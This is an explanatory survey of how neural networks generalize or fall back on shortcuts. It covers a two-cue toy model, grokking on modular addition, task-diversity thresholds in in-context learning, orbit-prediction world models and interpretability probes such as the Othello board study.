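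Suppose two numbers, A and B, describe each example. The label equals A, and B = 3A throughout the training data. The network predicts aA + bB, where a and b are its weights. On the training data this equals (a + 3b)A, so the training loss is zero whenever a + 3b = 1. The weights (1, 0) use only A, the weights (0, 1/3) use only B, and infinitely many other zero-loss pairs use both.

Taking half the squared error, the loss on one example is ½(a + 3b − 1)²A², and its gradient is

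(a + 3b − 1)A² × (1, 3).

Each step therefore changes b three times as much as a. If training starts from (0, 0), the weights move along the line b = 3a until they reach a + 3b = 1, at (0.1, 0.3). If B is later always zero in the data, the network outputs 0.1A, or 10% of the right answer.

Now suppose B is a tenth of A. Each step changes b a tenth as much as a, and training from zero ends at about (0.99, 0.099). Removing B leaves 99% of the right answer.

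B carries the same information in both versions, just as a length does in metres or centimetres. The network fits the training data perfectly in both, so the loss doesn't show that the network will fail without B in one version and be barely affected in the other. The inductive bias determines which solution training reaches, and here it depends on the size of the cue and on where training starts. A run that began at (1, 0) would stay there because its loss is already zero.

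The final weights also show that a solution with small weights isn't necessarily compact. In the first version, (0.1, 0.3) has the smallest sum of squares of any perfect solution, at 0.1, compared with 1 for using only A and about 0.11 for using only B. But it is less compact than either of those solutions because it uses two weights instead of one.

### How many examples reinforce a mechanism

Pope's hypothesis relies on how often training strengthens a circuit, rather than on program length. Suppose one circuit stores the answer to a single training example, while another gives the right answer on a thousand. Training strengthens the first circuit only when its one example comes up, and updates on other examples tend to erode it. Training strengthens the second a thousand times as often. Over many steps, general circuits should replace narrow ones. Pope offered this as an explanation of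 delayed generalization, in which a network memorizes its training examples long before it does well on new ones. In *Shared Gradient Discovery and Superposition*, Mircea, Sadrtdinov and colleagues propose a related mechanism for language models, in which gradients shared between examples lead to shared solutions that generalize. They report that this mechanism helps explain how circuits emerge.

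A circuit is general in Pope's sense if it gives correct predictions on many training examples. Generality in this sense can explain why a network would stop relying on memorized answers, but not why it would stop using a shortcut. The rule "copy the first bit" is right on all six recorded patterns, so the training data reinforce it exactly as often as the "majority" rule.

### Whether small steps lead there

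A trait can be extremely useful and still never develop. Critics of selection arguments give the example of a gunsmith who knows the basics of natural selection but very little biology. He reasons that wolves with sniper rifles would have far more offspring than other wolves, so wolves will eventually have them. He is right about the advantage, but no series of small mutations would give a wolf a rifle.

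Hubinger and colleagues call the same problem reachability. Gradient descent can find an algorithm only if the loss falls at almost every step along some path to it. This may be a serious obstacle to learning search, because much of a search procedure might have to be in place before it improves any answers.

One reply is that large networks have room for two methods at once. If methods F and G both give correct answers and the network outputs cF + (1 − c)G, training could lower c from 1 to 0 without ever raising the loss. But this assumes that the network already contains a working version of G. While F gives the right answers, building G would do little to lower the loss.

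Early shortcuts can block better solutions. In the two-cue example, the gradient is proportional to the remaining error, so learning stops when the error reaches zero, even if a shortcut removed it. A shortcut that is right on only 90% of examples leaves errors on the other 10%, which drive further learning. The X-ray classifier that recognized hospitals could still lower its loss by learning something about lungs, because the hospital did not determine the diagnosis.

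*The Low-Hanging Fruit Prior and sloped valleys in the loss landscape* (2023) argues that gradient descent usually refines the partial solution it already has, even if a simpler complete solution exists. Suppose an algorithm has two parts, each of which requires ten yes-or-no settings to be right and lowers the loss by itself. Finding the two parts in turn by blind guessing takes about 2 × 2¹⁰ ≈ 2,000 tries. An algorithm with only 15 settings, none of which lowers the loss until all are right, takes about 2¹⁵ ≈ 33,000 tries. The longer algorithm is easier to find because its parts can be found one at a time. On this view, trained networks should tend to be collections of simple mechanisms working in parallel.

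The post tests this on images that combine a handwritten digit with a background pattern. The digit and the pattern always have the same label from 0 to 9, so either is enough to classify the image. The network learned both at similar rates, so learning one useful cue did not prevent it from learning the other. The post explains this with a calculation in which each cue determines the label with certainty for 90% of images, the network guesses among ten labels on the rest, and the two cues fail independently. A network with both cues has to guess on only 1% of images, so its loss is a tenth of what it would be with either cue alone. Learning a second cue therefore reduces the loss further if that cue helps on images where the first one fails.

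The same post also examines networks that learn modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock. Circuits formed one after another, as the greedy account predicts, but pairs or triples often formed at almost the same time, which the account does not predict.

Reinforcement learning is further restricted because it can reinforce only what the agent has tried. If a bug in a video game awarded a million points for an exact sequence of 300 actions, an agent with a one-in-two chance of choosing each action correctly would complete the sequence about once in 10⁹⁰ attempts. In practice, training would never teach the sequence, despite the large reward.

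### The comparison with evolution

Human evolution is the standard example of a simple selection process with a very general result. It selected only for survival and reproduction, yet it produced brains that can design computers, which did not exist in the environment where those brains evolved.

Natural selection works on a population. Individuals vary through mutation and the mixing of their parents' genes, and the variants that leave more offspring spread. Gradient descent usually adjusts a single network, and it calculates which changes would help instead of relying on chance to produce them. Both processes make small changes to what already exists, so the problem of the armed wolf applies to both. Contributors to the AI Alignment Forum have argued over how similar the two processes are. One gave conditions under which they are mathematically equivalent, and another denied that gradient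 descent is just a more efficient genetic algorithm.

Natural selection and gradient descent also differ in how strongly they favour compactness. Natural selection acts on DNA, which determines brain structure only indirectly, so the genome has to describe the brain in compressed form, a constraint called the genomic bottleneck. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that this bottleneck may have favoured search in animals, and note that deep learning has no equivalent because gradient descent sets each weight directly. Vendrov sees this as a reason not to expect networks to use search merely because humans do. A commenter replied that Vendrov overestimates the bottleneck and that search is too useful to be a by-product of compression, since rules of thumb alone would not have produced printing presses or steam engines. Vendrov attributes human success mainly to language and imitation, which let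 people accumulate knowledge over generations.

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues against the analogy mainly on the basis of culture. The "sharp left turn" is a predicted sudden jump in AI capabilities, and people who predict it often point to how quickly humans overtook other species. Pope attributes the human jump to a peculiarity of evolution. If a brain makes two learning updates per second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while natural selection makes one. In other animals, almost everything an individual learns is lost when it dies. Once humans could pass on even a ten-thousandth of what they learned, knowledge accumulated about 100,000 times faster than genetic change.

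Pope argues that AI training has no comparable reserve of wasted learning, because developers put most of their computation into training one large model. He also attributes the breadth of human abilities to the growth of culture and science, which he compares to an expanding set of training data. The analogy therefore gives no reason to expect a sudden gain in generality unless the training data expands to match. Pope does think that progress could be rapid for other reasons, for instance if AI systems contribute to AI research or seek out new training data.

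His argument is about the speed of the change, so it does not rule out a more modest use of the analogy. Hubinger and colleagues present evolution as an illustration and "to some extent, an existence proof", and they do not expect the comparison to hold up under close scrutiny. Evolution does show that a process of small steps, guided by a narrow measure of success, can produce general problem-solvers. It gives little idea of how often this happens. Evolution also produced plants, which have no general problem-solving ability, and only one living species designs computers.

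### Volume in weight space

A rival account holds that the architecture of neural networks explains most of their ability to generalize. According to the volume hypothesis, among the weight settings that fit the training data, those that generalize well take up far more of weight space than those that generalize badly. If so, almost any method of fitting the data would usually find settings that generalize well, and gradient descent would not need a bias toward them.

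Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, prove a result of this kind for networks of ReLU units, which output zero whenever their input is negative. Their learner picks uniformly at random from all the weight settings that fit the training data, with each weight confined to a fixed range. They assume that a small network could explain the data, and they show that a large network contains many copies of it. Some units in the large network compute what the small network computes. The rest have strongly negative biases, which keep their outputs at zero, so the weights that multiply those outputs can take any value in the allowed range. The weights used to reproduce the small network can also vary slightly without changing the answers much. A single small network therefore corresponds to a large volume of weight settings.

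Bad solutions become rarer as the data grow. A network that is wrong on 1% of inputs has a chance of 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 23,000, of fitting 1,000 random examples. With enough examples, the bad networks that still fit take up much less volume than the copies of the small network. Madhow and Wang show that the error rate of the random learner is, with high probability, at most about

wdWD/n,

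up to constant and logarithmic factors. Here w and d are the width and depth of the small network, W and D are those of the large one, and n is the number of examples. A network with 1,000 units in each of ten layers has roughly ten million weights. If a network with ten units in each of three layers can explain the data, then wdWD is only 300,000. The number of examples needed therefore depends partly on the complexity of the problem and not just on the size of the network. Madhow and Wang also prove a version in which some labels are wrong. The learner has to fit the wrong labels too, but it still generalizes if there are few enough of them.

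This guarantee covers only unseen examples from the training distribution, so it does not extend to the committee's two missing patterns. A preference for functions that small networks can compute may also help on unseen tasks, but the theorem does not cover them.

The result also depends on the type of network. In the discussion of his post, Vendrov gave the example of a model that consists only of a square grid of numbers. Almost no random grid can be described more briefly than by listing its entries, so the pressure towards simple behaviour in such a model is negligible. This objection doesn't apply to the ReLU networks, because they can switch off unneeded units.

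### Guess and check

Researchers can test the volume hypothesis without gradient descent by using guess and check, which means redrawing all of a network's weights at random until the network fits the training data. This takes far too long for networks of practical size, so the experiments use small ones. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) describes two sets of experiments with conflicting results. Chiang and colleagues found that guess and check generalized about as well as gradient descent and improved in wider networks. Peleg and Hein identified confounding factors in that experiment and ran their own, in which guess and check did worse than gradient descent, especially in wide networks, and extra width helped only gradient descent. They also found that extra depth hurt both methods, but they treated this finding with caution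 because it contradicts a great deal of other evidence.

The methods can give different results in the two-cue example. Suppose someone draws a and b from independent bell curves with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and keeps only pairs for which a + 3b is extremely close to 1. Among these pairs, a averages 0.1, the same value gradient descent finds from zero. But its standard deviation is 0.95, so when B disappears, a typical pair could give anything from −85% to 105% of the right answer. The training data fix a + 3b but leave 3a − b as random as before. Gradient descent never changes 3a − b, so that combination stays at zero when training starts from zero.

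Alexander and colleagues prove that something similar happens in a simplified kind of network. The learner has to reconstruct a matrix, a rectangular table of numbers, from a limited set of measurements, each of which is a weighted sum of the entries. The true matrix has low rank, so a few rows are enough to generate all the others. The network represents its guess as a product of several matrices, optionally with a nonlinear function applied in between. The depth is the number of matrices in the product, and the width is the size of the dimensions they share. The test measurements are orthogonal to all the training measurements, so the training data alone place no constraint on the answers. The test is therefore more like the committee's missing patterns than an ordinary held-back sample.

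As the width grows, guess and check's performance on this test approaches that of a single random draw that ignores the training data. If the weights come from a bell curve, the gap shrinks at least as fast as 1/√k, where k is the width. This happens because the entries of the matrix produced by a very wide random network are nearly independent of each other, so fitting one set of measurements doesn't help predict the others. Earlier work had proved that gradient descent from small starting weights succeeds in the simplest version, with two matrices and no nonlinear function. Alexander and colleagues believe this is the first proven case in which guess and check generalizes worse than gradient descent.

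Depth has the opposite effect. A product of many random matrices is usually close to a matrix of rank one, in which every row is a multiple of one row. Alexander and colleagues prove that if the true matrix has rank one and the network is linear, the probability that guess and check generalizes badly falls at least as fast as 1/d as the depth d grows.

Alexander and colleagues checked both results by reconstructing 5 × 5 matrices of rank one from 15 measurements, with eight trials for each setting. Guess and check generalized worse as networks got wider and better as they got deeper. Gradient descent generalized well at all widths and depths, though less well with one activation function that the theorems do not cover. The two theorems use different distributions of random weights, so they do not describe a single network that grows first wider and then deeper. The width theorem also fixes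 how closely a network must fit the measurements, and they acknowledge that requiring a closer fit might let guess and check generalize well at any given width.

These results are compatible with those of Madhow and Wang. The bound wdWD/n grows with the width of the large network, so for a fixed number of examples it guarantees nothing once the network is wide enough. The width theorem also excludes ReLU networks, in which the small network has many copies because units can be switched off. The success of deep networks at guess and check depends on the problem. Random deep products tend to be close to rank one, which helps because the true matrix has rank one, but this tendency would hurt if the true matrix had five independent rows.

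## Small-scale experiments in which the true rule is known

Researchers can find out which solution a particular small network reaches by training it on problems they wrote themselves, which general arguments about gradient descent can't settle. They know the true rule, decide which cases the network sees, and can often test it on every case they held back. They can also change one thing, such as the number of training tasks, and retrain the network. Nobody can do this with a language model trained on much of the internet, because no one has a list of the tasks in the text or of the rules behind them.

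### Delayed generalization on modular addition

The best-known of these experiments uses modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. On a clock with 97 hours, numbered 0 to 96, 60 + 50 = 13. There are 97² = 9,409 such sums. Researchers train a network on a random portion of them and test it on the rest. The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicates that 13 comes after 12. It can fit the training sums by storing them in a kind of lookup table or by learning the operation itself. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, only the second works for all 9,409 sums.

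In 2022, Alethea Power and colleagues at OpenAI reported that their networks soon reached 100% accuracy on the training sums, while accuracy on sums held back from training stayed near chance. After a long period with no visible progress, accuracy on the held-back sums rose abruptly. The researchers called this "grokking", after a science-fiction writer's word for deep understanding. *From Approximation to Emergence* measures the delay as a ratio. A network that fits the training sums after 1,000 steps and the held-back sums after 100,000 has a delay of 100.

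Neel Nanda and colleagues took such a network apart in 2023 and found a trigonometric algorithm, which *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) describes as a sparse Fourier circuit because it uses only a few frequencies. For a frequency k, the network turns the number a into the angle 2πka/97 and stores its sine and cosine. It then combines the two inputs using the school identity

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

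and the matching one for sines. This gives the angle for a + b, and the wrap-around takes care of itself because angles repeat after a full turn. Finally, the network scores every possible answer c by cos(2πk(a + b − c)/97), which is exactly 1 for the right answer.

One frequency separates the candidates poorly. With k = 1, an answer that is off by one scores 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer. Adding the scores for k = 12 and k = 35 gives the right answer a total of 3 and the off-by-one answer 1.07, so a few frequencies are enough to distinguish them clearly.

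Weight decay, a setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, helps explain why the network switches from the lookup table to the trigonometric circuit. The lookup table needs large weights because it makes separate adjustments for thousands of sums, while the circuit reuses a few waves for all of them. Once the network has memorized the training sums, the loss is almost zero and its gradient barely changes the weights. Weight decay continues to shrink them, which favours the circuit because it needs less total weight. Nanda and colleagues found that the circuit grows gradually while test accuracy is still flat, and that accuracy jumps when the memorized answers fade. They could see this only because they already knew which algorithm to look for.

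Later work suggests an explanation for the delay. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) relates its length to the logarithm of how many times larger the weights are in the memorizing solution than in the general one. A logarithm makes sense because weight decay removes a fixed fraction at each step. If it reduces some measure of the weights' size by 0.1% per step, halving that measure takes about 700 steps and quartering it takes about 1,400. On this account, there should be no delay when memorizing doesn't need larger weights. The paper tests this on sparse parity, where the label depends on whether an odd number of a few chosen bits are 1. Memorizing didn't need larger weights there, and training and test accuracy rose together.

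The same paper reports that all 20 of its networks trained on modular multiplication generalized after a delay, and presents this as evidence from a structurally different task. The task is less different than it seems, because multiplication modulo a prime is addition with the numbers reordered. For example, on a clock with seven hours, the powers of 3 run 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5, and multiplying two of these numbers adds their positions in the list, counting from 0 and wrapping around at the end. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) studies models that generate their output by removing noise, and also finds a periodic structure.

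The delay also depends on choices that have little to do with the task. *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking* (2026), which covers 960 training runs, describes changes to the architecture and optimizer that shorten the delay, including one that keeps the network's internal activations on a sphere. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* argues that weight decay acts as a threshold for whether the Fourier structure forms at all. It also cites evidence that a network trained with some wrong labels can have one part that follows the rule and another that memorizes, so learning the rule need not erase what was memorized.

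All these tests use unseen examples of one practised task, so they say nothing about how the network would do on another.

### How many tasks a network needs to see

Experiments on in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in the prompt with no change to its weights, come closer to testing unseen tasks. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, asked how many tasks a network must train on before it can learn a new one this way.

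In the experiments by Raventós and colleagues, each task is a hidden list w of eight numbers. The network receives up to 16 pairs (x, y), where x is a random list of eight numbers and y is the weighted sum w·x plus noise. It predicts each y from the matching x and the earlier pairs. They drew a fixed set of M hidden lists from a bell curve and built every training sequence from one of them, with fresh x values and noise. They then tested the network on hidden lists outside that set.

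They could compare the network with two ideal predictors. The memorizing predictor assumes that w is one of the M practised lists and averages those lists, weighting each by how well it fits the examples. The general predictor, ridge regression, assumes only that w came from the bell curve.

A version with one number instead of eight shows the difference. Suppose training included only w = 1 and w = −1, the noise variance is 0.25, and the new task has w = 3. After the example x = 1, y = 3, the memorizing predictor puts almost all its probability on w = 1, because w = −1 fits even worse. Ridge regression estimates w as 3/(1 + 0.25) = 2.4. After 16 such examples, the ridge estimate is 2.95, while the memorizing predictor's is still 1.

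With up to about 64 practised tasks, the network behaved like the memorizing predictor, doing very well on those tasks and badly on new ones. With more tasks it behaved more like ridge regression, and at 2¹⁵ (about 33,000) it matched ridge regression's performance even on new tasks far from the practised ones.

Raventós and colleagues located a threshold by training the network on more sequences from the same tasks. With fewer than about 2¹⁴ tasks, the extra sequences made the network more like the memorizing predictor, but with more than 2¹⁵ they made it more like ridge regression. The second result is surprising because the memorizing predictor is the best possible one on the training distribution. A network above the threshold solves new tasks, but its training loss is slightly higher than it could have been.

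Too little training does not seem to explain this. When a smaller network, whose threshold lies between 2¹¹ and 2¹² tasks, was trained for four times as long, the threshold stayed where it was. Below the threshold, networks first moved towards ridge regression and then away from it, the reverse of the order in grokking. The time before they began to specialize grew roughly as M^0.47, where M is the number of tasks, so four times as many tasks almost doubled it.

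Three other variables shifted the threshold:

- Raising the number of dimensions from 8 to 16 and then 32 moved it from about 2¹⁴ to 2¹⁵ and 2¹⁶ tasks. This is roughly proportional to the dimension, although the space of possible tasks grows exponentially.
- Stronger weight decay lowered it, but also made the predictions worse.
- Extra layers or wider internal representations raised it in the small network, presumably because a larger network can memorize more tasks. Extra width had no effect on the threshold of the larger one.

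*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) finds the same shift from memorizing to generalizing in other settings, including one based on balls and urns. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) distinguishes two causes of this shift. The first is that memorizing slows down as the number of tasks grows, while the general circuit takes about the same time to form. This fits Pope's idea that training favours whatever more examples reinforce, since with M tasks, every sequence reinforces the general circuit but only one in M reinforces the memory of a given task. The second is probably limited capacity, because beyond some number of tasks the network can no longer store and retrieve them all.

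The new tasks in these experiments differ little from the practised ones, since all are linear regressions drawn from the same bell curve. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* makes the test harder by taking the training tasks from a cap on a sphere, centred on one pole, and the test tasks from around the opposite pole. Networks succeeded only when the cap reached about 120° from its pole, whatever the dimension. In three dimensions a cap of that size covers three quarters of the sphere, and in higher dimensions it covers more. A network therefore had to practise on tasks from most of the sphere before it could handle the rest, and many tasks from a small region would not have been enough.

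### Simple statistics come first

A network can also pass through several shortcuts in one training run. In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) tested whether networks rely on simple properties of the data before complex ones. For images, the simplest properties are the average values of individual pixels, followed by how pairs of pixels vary together, and later by properties that involve many pixels at once, such as the shape of an ear.

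They trained standard image classifiers on ordinary photographs and tested them at many points during training on two other kinds of images. The first were photographs of one class edited to match the simple statistics of another. A dog photograph edited to match the pixel values of goldfish pictures still plainly shows a dog, with reddish fur and slightly darker grass. The second were artificial images that matched the simple statistics of a class but were otherwise as random as possible. A network that relies only on simple statistics should misclassify the first kind and do well on the second.

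Early in training, the networks did both. On a collection with ten classes, one type of network assigned over 40% of the edited images to the class whose statistics the images had borrowed, a peak it reached after about 1,000 of 65,000 training steps. A network that ignored the edit would have assigned well below 10% of them to that class, 10% being the rate expected from guessing. Reliance on averages peaked earlier than reliance on pairs, and both later faded, often to below 10%. Network size made very little difference.

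Belrose and colleagues found a similar order in Pythia, a family of language models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. For text, the simple statistics are the frequencies of single tokens and of adjacent pairs. Within the first few hundred training steps, the models became good at predicting random text with these frequencies, then got worse at it as they learned more about real language. The larger models improved again after about 1,000 steps, but apparently by a different method, in-context learning, in which they worked out the pattern of each random sequence from its earlier tokens.

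They suggest this happens because the average loss can be written as a sum of terms, one for each statistic of the data, and the terms for complex statistics start out very small. Early in training, learning the simple statistics therefore reduces the loss the most. This argument is informal, and the experiments are stronger evidence.

A shortcut that uses a simple statistic should be strongest early in training, so a network may look much more dependent on it then than at the end of training. Whether the shortcut later fades depends on the errors it leaves. In the two-cue network, training had no errors left to correct.

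### A network that predicts orbits

Planetary motion can be used to test whether a model has learned the true rule, because accurate predictions are possible without it. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. Newton's law also applies to many problems outside the scope of Kepler's ellipses.

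Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network would make the same step. They simulated ten million solar systems and recorded each planet's position at intervals of a week or six months. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, with one token per bin, and trained a 109-million-parameter transformer (the type of network behind most language models) to predict the next position. It predicted orbits in new solar systems very well. Its average squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of repeating the last position.

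The inductive bias probe tests what a network has learned. It trains the network a little further on many small datasets that obey a proposed world model, then examines how the network fills in the missing answers. A network that has learned the world model should extend a few examples in ways that world model allows.

Their simplest case is a walker on a line with five positions. The input is a series of moves, and the state is the walker's current position. Starting from position 1, "right, right, left" and "right, stay" both end at position 2. Each small dataset gives every position a random label, 0 or 1, and shows the network 100 examples. The probe then computes two measures:

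- Respecting state (R-IB) is the chance that two inputs with the same state get the same answer.
- Distinguishing state (D-IB) is one minus the chance that two inputs with different states get the same answer.

Both measures are needed, since a network that always answers 1 respects state perfectly without distinguishing between any states. Vafa and colleagues rescale the measures so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. On five positions, the pretrained transformer scored 0.48 and 0.68, compared with 0.27 and 0.74 for the same architecture without pretraining. An LSTM, an older design with recurrent memory, scored 0.78 and 0.92. All of these networks had learned to predict legal moves 100% of the time.

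The walker experiment also suggests that the networks instead learned the distinctions that matter for the next token and were worse at the others. The walker's three middle positions allow the same moves, and only the two ends restrict them. All the networks confused positions with the same legal moves more often than positions with different ones. Vafa and colleagues found the same tendency in networks trained on the board game Othello.

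For orbits, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities, which vary continuously. The probe therefore measures how similar the network's answers are for two orbits and compares this with the similarity expected from an ideal learner that is given the state. The transformer did poorly, often giving similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar states.

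Vafa and colleagues then trained the model to predict the force itself. After fine-tuning on 1% of the forces in our solar system, it predicted the others badly. They also fine-tuned it on force strengths from thousands of simulated systems and used symbolic regression to search for a short formula that fit its predictions. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, all nonsensical. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)) and left out distance. A simple learner that was given the true state recovered Newton's law every time, so the data were sufficient to find it.

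A smaller test on three large language models from 2025 also gave mostly poor results. Each model was given an orbit of 450 positions, with the force at ten of them, and had to fill in the other forces. The prompt did not identify the numbers as forces, so the results are little evidence of whether the models knew Newton's law. They show only that the models didn't apply it to an unlabelled column of numbers.

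### Coordinates, accumulated errors and a shorter memory

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced the failure to three choices in the experiment. The first was to divide positions into bins. Each bin starts training with its own random vector, so the vectors of neighbouring bins are no more related than those of distant ones, and the network has to learn from the data that bin 3,000 lies next to bin 3,001. In the network that Vafa and colleagues had released, the best linear fit from these vectors to the true coordinates explained only 86% of the variation, and a circular orbit broke up into four fuzzy clouds. A network that represents positions this poorly can't calculate distance accurately, so it has little chance of finding a force that depends on distance.

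Liu and colleagues used simple one-dimensional waves to study how the map forms. With D training tokens and V bins, the error in the map was roughly proportional to V^1.33/D^1.15. Ten times as many bins therefore required about 14 times as much data for the same error. Using fewer bins helped far more than enlarging the network.

Giving the network the coordinates as plain numbers removes the need to learn a map, but it lets errors build up when the network predicts a long orbit. The network feeds each prediction back in as input, and small errors grow until the predicted planet falls into the sun or flies off. Bins limit this growth by forcing each prediction onto one of a fixed set of values. Liu and colleagues added random noise to the past positions during training so that the network learned to recover from errors. With the right amount of noise, plain numbers worked better than bins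 at every size of training set. Without it, bins could work better on large datasets, which may be why Vafa and colleagues had found them better.

The improved network learned ellipses but still not precise forces. Liu and colleagues found Newton's forces in the network only after they limited its input to the last two positions.

The reason lies in how the next position can be calculated. If r(t) is the planet's position and Δt is a short interval, then approximately

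r(t + Δt) = 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt².

The first two terms continue the planet in a straight line at its present speed. The last term bends its path towards the sun, and a(t) is the acceleration due to gravity, which is the force per unit of mass. A network that sees only two positions can compute the straight line from them, but to reduce its error further it has to compute the bend too.

A network given 100 positions can use an easier method. The sun is at one focus of the ellipse, so a few numbers for the ellipse's size, shape and direction determine the whole curve. The network can estimate these numbers from all the past positions and continue the curve. This method also handles noise better, because errors in many positions partly cancel. The two-position formula instead amplifies errors, turning a typical error of s in each position into an error of about 2.2s in the straight-line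 part.

Liu and colleagues tested how well a linear readout could recover the force and the properties of the ellipse from inside the networks. With a context of two positions, the readout accounted for 99.9% of the variation in force and about 90% of the variation in the ellipse's properties. With a context of 100 positions, it accounted for about 90% and 99.8%, respectively. The long-context network predicted future positions more accurately, so a developer who selected for lower error would have chosen the network without the law.

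The short context strongly encourages the network to use forces by removing the alternative. The experiment is also simpler than the original. Every orbit has the same central mass, so the network never had to learn how force depends on mass, and the time step is short and fixed. In half of the original sequences, the step was six months, long enough for the Earth to go halfway round the sun, so a single calculation of force is of little use. Liu and colleagues speculate that a network with the true mechanism would handle situations far outside its training data, but finding forces inside the network does not show that it would use them in those situations.

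### Whether the test destroys what it measures

In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) dispute the original result on different grounds, arguing that the network had learned something about forces and that fine-tuning erased it. They repeated the orbit experiment with a transformer of the same size, but kept its weights fixed and trained only a linear readout to predict the force from its internal activity. On 50 test sets outside the training distribution, the predictions had a correlation of 0.91 with the true forces. After full fine-tuning, the correlation was 0.05. The same kind of readout applied to the raw positions reached only 0.45, so much of the accuracy depended on the network's processing of those positions.

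They attribute the damage to the narrow fine-tuning data, which contained stars of only one mass, whereas pretraining had covered a wide range. During fine-tuning, information about speed and distance weakened in the deeper layers, while information about mass survived. This objection applies to the experiment on our own solar system, but it applies less well to the nonsensical formulas, because Vafa and colleagues obtained those after fine-tuning on 9,000 systems whose stars ranged from half to five times the sun's mass.

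Fine-tuning can also make a network look better than it is. Internò and colleagues tested networks on a simulated supernova that none of the networks had learned to predict well. A linear readout of the energy was off by 140% on average, while full fine-tuning reduced the error to 18% because the network learned the answer during the test.

A correlation of 0.91 doesn't show that the network computes forces. It corresponds to about 83% of the variation, and the long-context network of Liu and colleagues reached about 90% even though it fits ellipses. An accurate description of an orbit contains a good deal of information about the force, so a readout this accurate can't distinguish Newton's method from Kepler's. The formula that Internò and colleagues extracted did contain a 1/r² term, but it also contained a leftover expression in distance and mass.

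The three results are compatible if the network held rough information about forces without relying on it for new tasks. A linear readout tests whether the network holds the information, while the inductive bias probe tests whether it uses that information when learning a new task from a few examples. The probe is closer to what a developer wants to know about unseen tasks. But a poor score may reflect the fine-tuning as well as the network, and repeating the probe with an adaptation method that changes the network less would help to separate the two.

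### What moves a network from shortcut to rule

Most of the changes that worked in these experiments made the shortcut harder to learn or the rule easier. Weight decay penalizes the large weights that a lookup table needs, and training on more tasks slows memorization. Using plain coordinates means the network does not have to learn distance before it can learn gravity. Restricting the context to two positions prevents the network from using the ellipse as a shortcut.

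Longer training led networks to the true rule on modular addition, but moved the regression networks away from it when they had too few tasks. Whether more data helped or hurt also depended on whether the number of tasks was above the threshold. Larger networks are not always more general either, since the small regression network needed more tasks to learn the rule when its capacity was increased. These experiments therefore don't let us predict whether a model will become more general if we know only that its developer plans to make it bigger and train it longer on more data.

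The evidence that such results carry over to large models is uneven. The order in which networks learn statistics has the best support, because Belrose and colleagues observed it in language models of up to 12 billion parameters. The task-diversity threshold is harder to apply to language models. Raventós and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't clear how to divide a large body of text into tasks or measure their diversity. They conjecture that a moderate threshold in regression may mean that language models can solve many tasks unlike their training text. Grokking may also be harder to apply, because the experiments repeat a small table of sums many times, while language models usually see most of their training text only a few times and have less opportunity to memorize it all before learning anything general.

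The exact thresholds transfer even less well to other settings, because they changed with the dimension of the problem, the size of the network and the amount of weight decay. Raventós and colleagues found their threshold by training networks above and below it, which a developer who can afford only one large training run cannot do.

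## What trained networks compute internally

A developer with only one trained model can still inspect its internal computation. In the committee example, the developer could in principle tell whether the model computes "majority" or "copy the first bit" before the chair is outvoted, because only "majority" uses the other two bits.

### Probes, interventions and circuit tracing

While a network processes an input, each of its neurons produces a number called an activation. A probe is a small separate program that researchers train to read some quantity from the activations. If the probe works on new inputs, the activations contain information about that quantity. However, the network may not use that information, and a powerful probe may compute the quantity itself. Researchers therefore often run the same probe on an untrained network for comparison.

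In an intervention, researchers change a network's activations partway through its computation and observe the effect on its output. They may switch off some units (ablation) or substitute activations from a different input. If the output changes as predicted, the network was probably using the part they changed. If nothing changes, another part may be doing the same job. Sometimes the change has to be much larger than any that occurs naturally, which makes it less clear what the part does in normal operation.

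Circuit tracing follows a computation through a network's layers. In the version that *Circuit Tracing* describes, researchers train a more readable "replacement model" to imitate parts of the network. Its components, or features, often match a recognizable concept, such as "Texas" or "a number ending in 5". The researchers trace which features influence which on a given prompt, then intervene on the original network to check the result. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied this method to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They found it informative for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples are the successes. Circuit tracing can therefore show that a mechanism exists, but not how common it is.

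### A network that tracks an Othello board

In the board game Othello, a player places a disc to trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between it and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network received only a list of the squares played, as arbitrary symbols, with no information about the board, the colours or the rules. On new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained network. They also trained a copy without any games that began at C5, one of the four possible openings. Its error rate was still only 0.02%, so it had not simply memorized games.

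They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the network's activations. The best probe was wrong on 1.7% of squares, compared with about 26% on an untrained network. To test whether the network used this information, they adjusted the activations until the probe's output showed one disc in the other colour. The network's predicted moves then differed from the legal moves on the edited board by an average of 0.12 errors per position. An edit with no effect would have given an average of 2.68. The intervention worked at least as well on boards that no legal game can reach, with 0.06 errors instead of 2.59. Those boards can't have occurred in training, so the network's method of finding legal moves extends beyond the positions in its training data.

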